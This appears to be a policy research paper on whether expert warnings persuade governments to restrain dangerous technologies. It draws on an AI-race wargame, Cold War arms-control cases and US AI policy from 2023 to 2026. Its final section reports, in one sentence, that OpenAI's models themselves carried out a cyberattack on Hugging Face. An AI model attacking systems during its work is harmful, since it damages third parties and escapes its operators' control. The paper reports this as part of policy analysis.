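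In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology together, at least one team usually cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Still, at least one team argued for safety in nearly every game. Some games included a pause before anyone reached the most advanced systems, and these tended to end better. Players seemed more willing to stop early than to give up a finished system.

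In the illustrative game earlier in this report, a state had the strongest reason to hold back when each project posed a separate danger. The separate safety rolls created that situation, and the teams still deployed. This looks like good evidence for the realist view that knowing about a danger does not stop people from racing. But there are several reasons to give it little weight as evidence about governments:

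- Players were acting. Someone who fears AI may deploy it in the game because he thinks the executive he is playing would.
- Nobody suffers if the world ends at the end of an afternoon. A team that holds back on the last turn gives up its chance of winning and gains no extra time to make the system safe.
- The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and then wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.
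- The groups that arranged games were mostly universities, training courses, think tanks and companies. Most games took place in Europe or North America, so what the "Chinese" teams did mainly shows how Westerners imagine China.

The game also had no comparison group. Testing whether expert warnings make a difference would require giving them to some teams and not to others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that playing can greatly change what people think about AI, but this is an impression from talking to players, and they left a proper test to a separate study. If they are right, the game may be more useful for persuading officials than for predicting what they would do.

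### From tax letters to national security

The mayors in Brazil heard about several trials of a policy that other governments had already used. The officials in Hjort's experiment also trusted large samples more than small ones. Experts who warn about losing control of AI have only indirect evidence, and none of these studies tested how officials respond to indirect evidence.

Secrecy makes persuasion harder to predict. People without access to the intelligence had no good way to correct the US Air Force's inflated missile estimates in the late 1950s. Much of the evidence about a rival's AI would also be secret, and companies have become more secretive about their research. Secrecy also weakens the long-run pressure that Dahlmann and Petersen rely on, because a politician's credibility suffers only if voters can see the evidence he is ignoring.

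High stakes could make officials either more or less responsive to expert evidence. A national government can spend years studying a question, while the mayors in Brazil heard about theirs for 45 minutes, so experts could have a larger effect on governments than the small one found there. But officials who have staked their reputations on winning an AI race have more to lose by changing their minds than a councillor who favours public schools.

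A larger gap is that these experiments were about how officials pursue their goals, and none was designed to change the goals themselves. The Brazilian mayors already wanted people to pay their taxes, and they heard in the session how to get more people to do so, which is simple learning in Nye's terms. The Danish experiment came closest to testing a change in goals, because the evidence challenged a political commitment, and its results were the least encouraging for experts.

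Finally, a tax letter works whatever neighboring towns do, so a mayor who believes the evidence can act on it alone. His town's policy is therefore a reasonable guide to what he believes. A president's AI policy is a poorer guide to his beliefs, because it also depends on what he expects his rival to do. Results about beliefs may therefore apply to national security better than results about policy. In a more useful experiment, researchers would show security officials evidence about losing control of AI and tell a random half of them that China's leaders had seen and accepted it. They would then ask the officials whether they would prefer to win the race or have both sides hold back, and separately what they would advise their government to do now. The first answer would show what the officials wanted, and comparing the two groups' advice would show how much China's position affected what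 they were willing to do.

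## How scientists' advice fared in earlier arms races

Nobody has run such an experiment on security officials, but several times during the Cold War scientists urged American or Soviet leaders to give up a weapon that the other side might build. Historians can now read many of the records of those decisions, including the scientists' advice. In one of the four cases below, the leader overruled his official advisers. In another, both rivals accepted a limit that scientists had proposed. In the other two, only one side held back.

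### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. American officials began to argue about whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked the scientists on its General Advisory Committee for advice. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. All eight members at its October meeting opposed an all-out effort to develop the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

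In 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, though its members gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected because the bomb's power had no upper limit, so using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply as a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join the United States in pledging not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a rival's test would probably be detectable.

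The committee advised that one particular weapon would add little to American security and do great harm. It was not asking the government to leave the arms race. In the same report, it told the commission to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The commission passed this advice to Truman with its own recommendations. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), three of the five commissioners recommended against building the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls and build the bomb if that failed. Dean warned that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. All five agreed that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably build such a bomb about as quickly as the Americans could,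 but the memorandum offered no evidence that Soviet work had begun.

Truman then asked three officials for advice: David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed the weapon; Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, who favoured it; and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who was undecided. According to an account published by Oxford University Press, Johnson bypassed the other two and sent the military chiefs' recommendation straight to the president. Truman had already decided when the three met him on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that Lilienthal timed at seven minutes. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and the officials said yes.

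That day Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including this one, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that he also ordered a review of American aims in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. So he chose to pursue the weapon before his officials had worked out how it fitted the country's strategy. The New York Review of Books recounts that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

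The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb with some hydrogen fuel in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, reviewed the decision in the 1970s in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the committee's opposition had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited and still responded in time to a Soviet test. But American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet project, which had begun in 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading physicists, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American decision to give up the bomb as a trick or a sign of weakness.

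Of the four cases, this one best supports realists. Truman had a clear recommendation from a committee of eminent scientists, but his belief about the rival's ability outweighed it. The support is weaker because he was also hearing from scientists who favored the project. The commission told him that several had become "missionaries" for it and that others just as distinguished opposed it. Some of the opposition also depended on technical doubts. Oppenheimer stopped resisting after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951, which he later called "technically sweet". In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a Defense Department memorandum to Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, Foster asked for a fresh look at the scale of the effort because recent developments were so significant.

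### Missile defence, 1960s to 1972

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists and scientists developed the argument that two nuclear powers would both be less safe if either could shoot down incoming missiles, even though it seems obvious that this ability would make a country safer.

Suppose, for example, that each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side has reason to strike first. Now suppose one side builds defences that can stop 90 missiles. If it strikes first, only 10 of the victim's remaining missiles will get through. The other side must then build many more missiles, or plan to launch the ones it has before an attack arrives, which makes war by mistake more likely.

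Adler traced this idea from a few experts to the 1972 treaty. Some were economists and mathematicians at RAND, which advised the Air Force and had shown how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to surprise attack. Others were physicists who had worked on air defence. One of the physicists, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a government study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept trying to match the American military effort. He became President Kennedy's science adviser. The experts also reached readers outside government. A special issue of the journal *Daedalus* on arms control, published in 1960, sold well, and an enlarged edition sold out its first 20,000 copies.

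By the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had accepted the argument, although most senior officers found such theories odd. But the Soviet Union had paraded what looked like an interceptor missile in 1964, and Congress and the military chiefs wanted an American system. In a speech in September 1967, McNamara argued that defending against a Soviet attack was futile, but he also announced a smaller system, Sentinel, which he justified mainly by the threat from China. Someone who looked only at that decision would have wrongly concluded that the experts had failed to persuade him.

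Adler also traced how the idea spread to the Soviet Union. American scientists presented it in 1964 at a Pugwash conference in India, one of a series that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. A smaller group of Soviet and American experts began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years, but made little progress at first. When President Johnson and McNamara raised the idea with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, he replied that defensive weapons save lives and that offensive ones were the problem.

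Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, cut to one in 1974. Adler concluded that ideas first worked out by American experts had become the basis of an agreement between rivals. But he also listed other Soviet motives:

- the Americans were ahead in technology;
- both sides would soon have missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target;
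- the Soviet leaders wanted to make their new equality with the United States official;
- they wanted better relations with the West, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy.

Each of these could explain why a government would sign while still thinking defences were good in themselves. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a general reason for caution, arguing that states often use arms control negotiations to compete with one another. President Nixon also had a political reason to bargain. His missile defence plan had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so he was trading away a system that Congress might not have paid for. Scientists had helped to create the opposition in Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence issues were against it.

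There is good evidence that experts changed the United States' strategic interests, but weaker evidence that they changed the Soviet Union's. American officials came to believe that having more of a weapon would make the country less secure, and some said so when it was unpopular. We know that Soviet officials rejected this argument and later signed a treaty consistent with it.

The restraint lasted, and both sides could check compliance with satellites because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. When the Soviet Union put a radar in a forbidden place near Krasnoyarsk, American satellites spotted it, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach. The treaty survived until 2002, when George W. Bush withdrew from it, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. While it was in force, both countries gave up the race in defences but continued the race in offensive weapons,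 adding thousands of warheads.

### Biological weapons, 1969

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, began advising the US government's arms control agency in 1963. On a visit to the Army's biological weapons centre, he asked why the United States needed such weapons, and an officer told him that they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason not to develop them, because a rich country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people.

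That argument is a clear example of an expert telling a state what its interest is. Meselson based it on the country's position in the world as well as on biology, and appealed to national security rather than conscience. He made it for years without success. In the mid-1960s he also helped organise a petition against chemical and biological weapons, which about 5,000 scientists signed.

In 1969 Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague of Meselson, became Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers on germ weapons. Nixon ordered a review, in which a panel of his science advisers also recommended giving up the weapons. The military chiefs wanted to keep an offensive programme. But Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and many civilian officials thought that germ weapons added little, because they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might spread to friendly troops,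 while nuclear weapons already deterred any enemy. This judgement was convenient, and it perhaps underrated the weapons, since American trials over the Pacific had suggested that biological agents could kill people across a large area.

American officials knew little about Soviet work on biological weapons, which was far easier to hide than missiles. In November 1969 Nixon nevertheless renounced these weapons without waiting for Moscow, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. He later extended the ban to toxins. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said the United States would answer any germ attack against it with nuclear weapons.

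In 1972 the two countries joined a convention that banned the weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but in the 1990s he led the investigation that disproved it. Some veterans of the Soviet programme said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

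The United States did not restart its offensive programme, even after Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992. Its restraint therefore survived changes of government and a rival's secret advantage, as the top level of the five-level test requires. But the United States probably gave up little, because most of Nixon's advisers did not value the programme. The Soviet government signed the treaty but still wanted the weapons at least as much as before.

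Meselson's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the 1968 election. He had given much the same advice under Kennedy and Johnson, but policy changed only under Nixon. Nixon, under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, had other reasons to change it, and Meselson's arguments probably helped officials justify the decision.

### Soviet restraint in the 1980s

The Soviet political system gave scientists few ways to press the government in public. Yet the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1995 that a network of disarmament supporters from several countries had considerable success in changing Soviet security policy during the 1980s. His two main examples were nuclear testing and missile defence.

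He explained this by what he saw as a paradox. In a highly centralised state, outsiders find it hard to reach anyone with influence, but if they persuade the leader, the rest of the government has to follow. When Soviet politics opened up after 1989, the same people could promote their ideas more freely but found it harder to get the government to act on them.

The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev and knew many American arms control scientists. In August 1985, five months after taking office, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted it could detect small Soviet tests. To help answer that objection, Velikhov arranged in the summer of 1986 for American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, to install instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

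Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after 18 months. The halt had hindered its weapons designers somewhat, and the United States had promised nothing in return. But American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had finished a busy series of tests just before the halt, which made an early pause less of a sacrifice.

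The dispute over missile defence began in 1983, when President Reagan announced that the United States would seek a shield against nuclear missiles. Many in the Soviet arms industry wanted to build something similar. A committee of Soviet scientists that included Velikhov argued that decoys, extra warheads and other cheap countermeasures could defeat an American shield. American scientists had brought much the same reasoning to India in 1964. Soviet design bureaus still won approval for a large programme in 1985, but most of it never produced a weapon. At first Gorbachev refused to cut nuclear missiles unless Reagan limited his plan. In 1987 he dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries agreed to eliminate them.

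The Soviet economy was weak and Gorbachev wanted to move money away from the military, so he might have rejected an expensive copy of Reagan's programme even if physicists had not advised him. Evangelista has a stronger case that the physicists influenced the form of Soviet restraint, because a government that only wanted to save money had no need to let Americans put instruments near its test site.

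### What the four cases have in common

The table compares the four decisions. The entries for expert agreement and perceived value are judgements, and another reader of the same history might fill in some of them differently.

| Case | Expert agreement | Weapon's perceived value | Visibility of the rival's conduct | Means of verification | Result on the five-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
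| Hydrogen bomb, United States, 1950 | Official advisers united, other leading scientists against them | High, because the Soviet Union might get one | Poor | Could probably detect tests, but not research | None: the government sped up |
| Missile defence, both countries, 1972 | Broad, with prominent dissenters | Disputed: costly and easy to overwhelm | Good | Satellites | Level 5, for defences only |
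| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | Broad | Low for a nuclear power | Very poor | None | United States: level 5, at little cost. Soviet Union: level 1 |
| Nuclear testing, Soviet Union, 1985–1987 | Broad among Gorbachev's scientific advisers | Moderate | Good | Seismic instruments, some on site | Level 4, for 18 months |

Perceived military value matches the results best. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which draws on a wider history of arms control, similarly argues that states want limits when a weapon's horror or destabilising effects outweigh its perceived military value, and that limits must also be feasible. The hydrogen bomb was as horrible as any weapon in the table, but Truman thought he could not do without it.

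However, how valuable a weapon seems to leaders partly depends on experts. Missile defence looked valuable until strategists explained why it might not be, and Meselson used the low price of germ weapons as an argument against them. It is also circular to say that a leader gave up a weapon because he placed a low value on it if the only evidence of that low value is that he gave it up.

Verification mattered less than one might expect to whether a state took the first step toward restraint. Nixon gave up biological weapons with no means of checking on the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing even though he could see that the United States had not. Verification mattered more to whether both sides held back. The two sides could monitor each other's compliance with the missile defence treaty, and it largely held. They could not do this for the biological weapons convention, which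 failed.

In 1950 the official advisers agreed with one another and had access to the president, but their advice did not prevail. In the later cases the scientists also had an ally close to the leader, or became officials themselves. Lilienthal was such an ally in 1950, but Johnson's access to Truman was at least as good.

In all four cases, the advisers could also point out that the country would keep a nuclear arsenal. Oppenheimer's committee thought atomic bombs were enough to respond to a hydrogen bomb attack. Nixon relied on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, the missile defence treaty left both sides able to retaliate, and Gorbachev stopped testing bombs but kept the thousands he had. The scientists who succeeded were asking leaders to give up one weapon while keeping another that protected them.

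Four cases cannot show which of these conditions was necessary, because several of them changed together. The cases are also not independent, since they involved the same two countries and some of the same people, and later scientists had learned from earlier defeats. They are well known partly because something surprising happened, so three examples of restraint out of four don't show how often scientists succeed. The American arms controllers who won the argument over missile defence also tried and failed to stop missiles with several warheads, and that failure affected the number of weapons more than their victory did.

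### How well the comparison fits AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas drew on Adler's study and took three lessons from nuclear history: states can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into institutions; organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control; and complex military systems will have accidents even when people are supposed to control them. The second lesson, which the missile defence case supports, is that experts *can* have this effect. It does not establish how often they will, or whether they can do so with a technology that leaders value more.

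Maas was writing about military uses, such as autonomous weapons. The comparison is harder to make for advanced AI, which is a wider category. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in that literature tended to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They also often raised other differences from nuclear weapons: AI is mostly software, it changes very quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments share no view of its risks comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

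Some of these differences affect the conditions in the table. In 1949 both the advisory committee and the commission stressed that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use, so a country that renounced it would give up only a weapon. A country that gave up more capable AI might also give up medical research, economic growth and tax revenue. AI's perceived value is therefore even further above that of biological weapons than the hydrogen bomb's was.

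Verification is also harder for AI than it was for missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

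However, inspectors may not need to look inside the models. According to Hatz, the researcher Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than nuclear checks that states have managed before, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Under the missile defence treaty, each side similarly looked for large radars rather than reading the other's plans.

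Hatz also describes a failed proposal that may be more instructive than the successes, the 1946 American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One study in her review concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same study argued that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The timing of the missile defence treaty fits this argument, because the Soviet Union had by then roughly caught up in long-range missiles. If rough equality is a condition for mutual limits, an American president who is confident of a lead in AI will see less reason to accept them, and a Chinese leader will suspect any limit that preserves that lead.

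Hatz thinks the comparison still has some use despite these differences. She found that scholars also use nuclear history to borrow concepts, to learn what will not work, and to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. But a comparison that helps scholars generate policy ideas may still be poor at predicting what governments will do.

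AI experts may in one respect have an easier argument to make than Oppenheimer's committee did. A hydrogen bomb mainly threatened other countries, so an American president could think that his own made him safer. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI warn that a system could endanger the country that built it, whatever its rival does. A leader who believed them would have a reason for restraint that Truman lacked. But AI experts would first have to persuade a leader that the danger is real, whereas Truman did not doubt that a hydrogen bomb, if it could be built, would do what his scientists said.

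## How United States policy changed, 2023 to 2026

Researchers made their first serious attempt to persuade American leaders of that danger in 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the previous November had given them an audience. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

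### Biden's order, October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), he used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government. The companies ran these tests themselves, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test models.

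Researchers had been urging governments to have models tested for dangerous abilities, so they can claim some credit for what Biden ordered. They were probably not the only reason he acted. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press at the time that fake AI images and cloned voices had alarmed Biden, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries.

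The order barely reached the third level of the five-level test, because it required developers to report on their work but did not slow it. There is also little sign that the government valued AI less. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists measures to improve American innovation, competition and leadership among the order's contents. The administration had also tightened its chip controls on China two weeks before signing the order.

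Biden's officials were still working for a lead in AI when they left office. In January 2025 they announced wider chip controls, which Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said would keep the most advanced AI technology away from foreign adversaries, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). A day later, Vice President Harris defended an order to speed up data centre construction, saying it was "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI" (*Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, 2025). The administration had grown more afraid of AI, but it wanted to lead in it at least as much as before.

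### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, which in effect ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

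In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan. The plan, as reproduced by Chiang, calls itself a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race. The same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order that gives "continued technological dominance" as one of its aims.

The election explains this turn better than any change in expert advice. Researchers were giving the same warnings in February 2025 as they had the previous autumn, and the government began to ignore them as soon as its leaders changed. Trump seems to have chosen new advisers who suited a position he already held. One was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became his "AI and crypto czar" and spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to capture regulators. According to The Week's *AI*, investors such as Marc Andreessen had objected to Biden's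 work with the AI companies on testing and then supported Trump in the election.

On the five-level test, the United States fell from the third level to the second. It no longer imposed binding requirements on its developers, but it kept its testing body, CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

A state's willingness to drop rules is one sign that its interest in AI has risen. The evidence here is mixed, because Kamala Harris had called AI leadership imperative six days before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's officials may have valued leadership about as much as Biden's had, but thought the dangers were exaggerated.

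### Mythos, April and May 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic said the model could find such weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The company gave about 50 companies access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

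Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before releasing it, a source told Claims Journal. A week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of large technology companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cited CNBC.

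*How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) described an April call that may have been the same one. Vance, alarmed in part by a White House briefing, told the company heads that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not defend them. On 7 April, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

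The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes because it wanted limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, still met Dario Amodei that month (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*).

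By early May officials were considering an order that might include a formal government review of new models before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said companies should release such models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. CAISI had just announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later its staff were told to take down the web page about the agreements, and were given no reason.

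The White House then invited company heads to watch Trump sign a milder order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Sacks, who had left his post in March, had called Trump that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Trump told reporters that the White House postponed the signing because he did not want to do anything to get in the way of the country's lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he said. He thought the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

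According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Sacks had made much the same argument to Trump in private, warning that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. They also quote a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, China may have been a publicly acceptable reason for something he wanted to do anyway.

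### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days later, in private. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government computers and repairing weak software, but the third section covers new models. Trump told several agencies to do two things within 60 days:

- create a secret set of tests to decide when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) making the decision;
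- design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government early access to such models and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who would get them next.

The main change from the May draft was a shorter notice period. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the signed order allowed up to 30, according to a comparison of the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does.

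In both versions, Trump ruled out using this section to create compulsory licensing. The only other notable change was a requirement to consult the Commerce Secretary as well as the standards agency below him. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's lawyer, thought Sacks had won the battle over delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

This makes Trump's explanation harder to accept as it stands. If an optional review endangered the lead over China on 21 May, cutting its maximum length by 60 days removed only part of the danger. The cut did matter to companies that planned to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, a critic of heavy regulation, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, a 90-day delay would hurt a company's business.

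In the order, Trump expressed no doubt that more capable AI was worth having. He wrote that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations", and promised to enhance America's "global AI dominance". The order belongs at the second level of the test because it created ways to study models but placed no binding requirements on developers.

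Within two weeks, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down two models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the result as effectively a licensing system that could later extend to other laboratories.

The ban looks like the third level, and perhaps briefly the fourth, since the country lost the use of two of its best models. But it was temporary and applied to a company with enemies in the administration. Amazon had told Bessent it was concerned about the safety of Anthropic's models, so the government had at least one reason for the ban besides the feud. A rule for all developers would have been much better evidence that officials had changed their minds about AI.

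### Five explanations for the spring

The timing is consistent with expert briefings having influenced policy. Anthropic's warnings reached officials before the public heard of Mythos, and Vance became alarmed after a briefing. Experts also supplied some of the policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the planned review resembled one that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. But the experts who warned officials about Mythos worked for the company that made it. One US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

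The same administration had dismissed warnings about dangerous AI for over a year, so something besides the advice must have changed. The most likely explanation is the demonstration, which gave officials a working model to worry about instead of a forecast. They did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims, because the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Even Sacks, who denied that the threat was existential, said the country had to strengthen its computer systems at once.

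The demonstration explains only part of what the government did. One source told Axios (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*) that a plan for the Pentagon to test models bought by government was being developed before Mythos appeared. Kahn also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by the company and by Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos and looked less closely when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. If officials had reacted only to the models' capabilities, they would have treated the two more alike.

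The effects of the briefings and the demonstration are also hard to separate, because most officials learned what Mythos could do from someone who explained it to them. They probably would not have listened if the model had not existed, and they would have had trouble understanding it on their own. Haas expected roughly this pattern, in which a shock makes leaders look for experts.

Sacks's departure also fits the timing of the change. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted by The Week, counted it among three causes, along with Mythos and new AI rules in other countries. Without Sacks in his post, Silicon Valley had lost one of its ways of pitching a hands-off policy to Trump. But Sacks still had influence. He attended briefings on the draft and then helped stop the signing with a phone call. Trump signed a similar order soon afterwards, so Sacks could apparently only delay the policy. The Week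 reported that he was "pushed out" of his post, while Kahn wrote that he stepped down. If colleagues pushed him out because they already wanted a different policy, his departure was partly a result of the change.

Public opinion was moving the same way. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, although the institute campaigns for such rules and published the result only on 22 May. Voters' other worries were mostly about jobs, children and data centres near their homes, and the order addressed none of these. A president trying to please voters would also have had little reason to sign it in private. Public opinion may have helped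 to revive the order after 21 May, but it does not explain well why officials began work on it in April.

There is strong evidence that the government wanted to use Mythos. The Treasury and other agencies sought access, and an official told Axios that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. The White House opposed the company's plan to serve 120 companies instead of 50, citing security and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government too. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power. In the June order, Trump told officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities get covered models where appropriate, and he gave the government the chance to see new models first.

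Officials' wish to use the model therefore explains much of the order's contents, but not the whole effort, because agencies that only wanted Mythos could have bought access without creating a framework for every developer. Most plausibly, Mythos, as explained in briefings, prompted officials to act in April, and their wish to use such models shaped what they asked for. Fear of falling behind China, or an argument about falling behind that Trump found convenient, then kept the policy voluntary.

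### Break-ins, an accord and new chip controls

In July OpenAI's models themselves carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whereas the danger with Mythos had mainly been that people might misuse it. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

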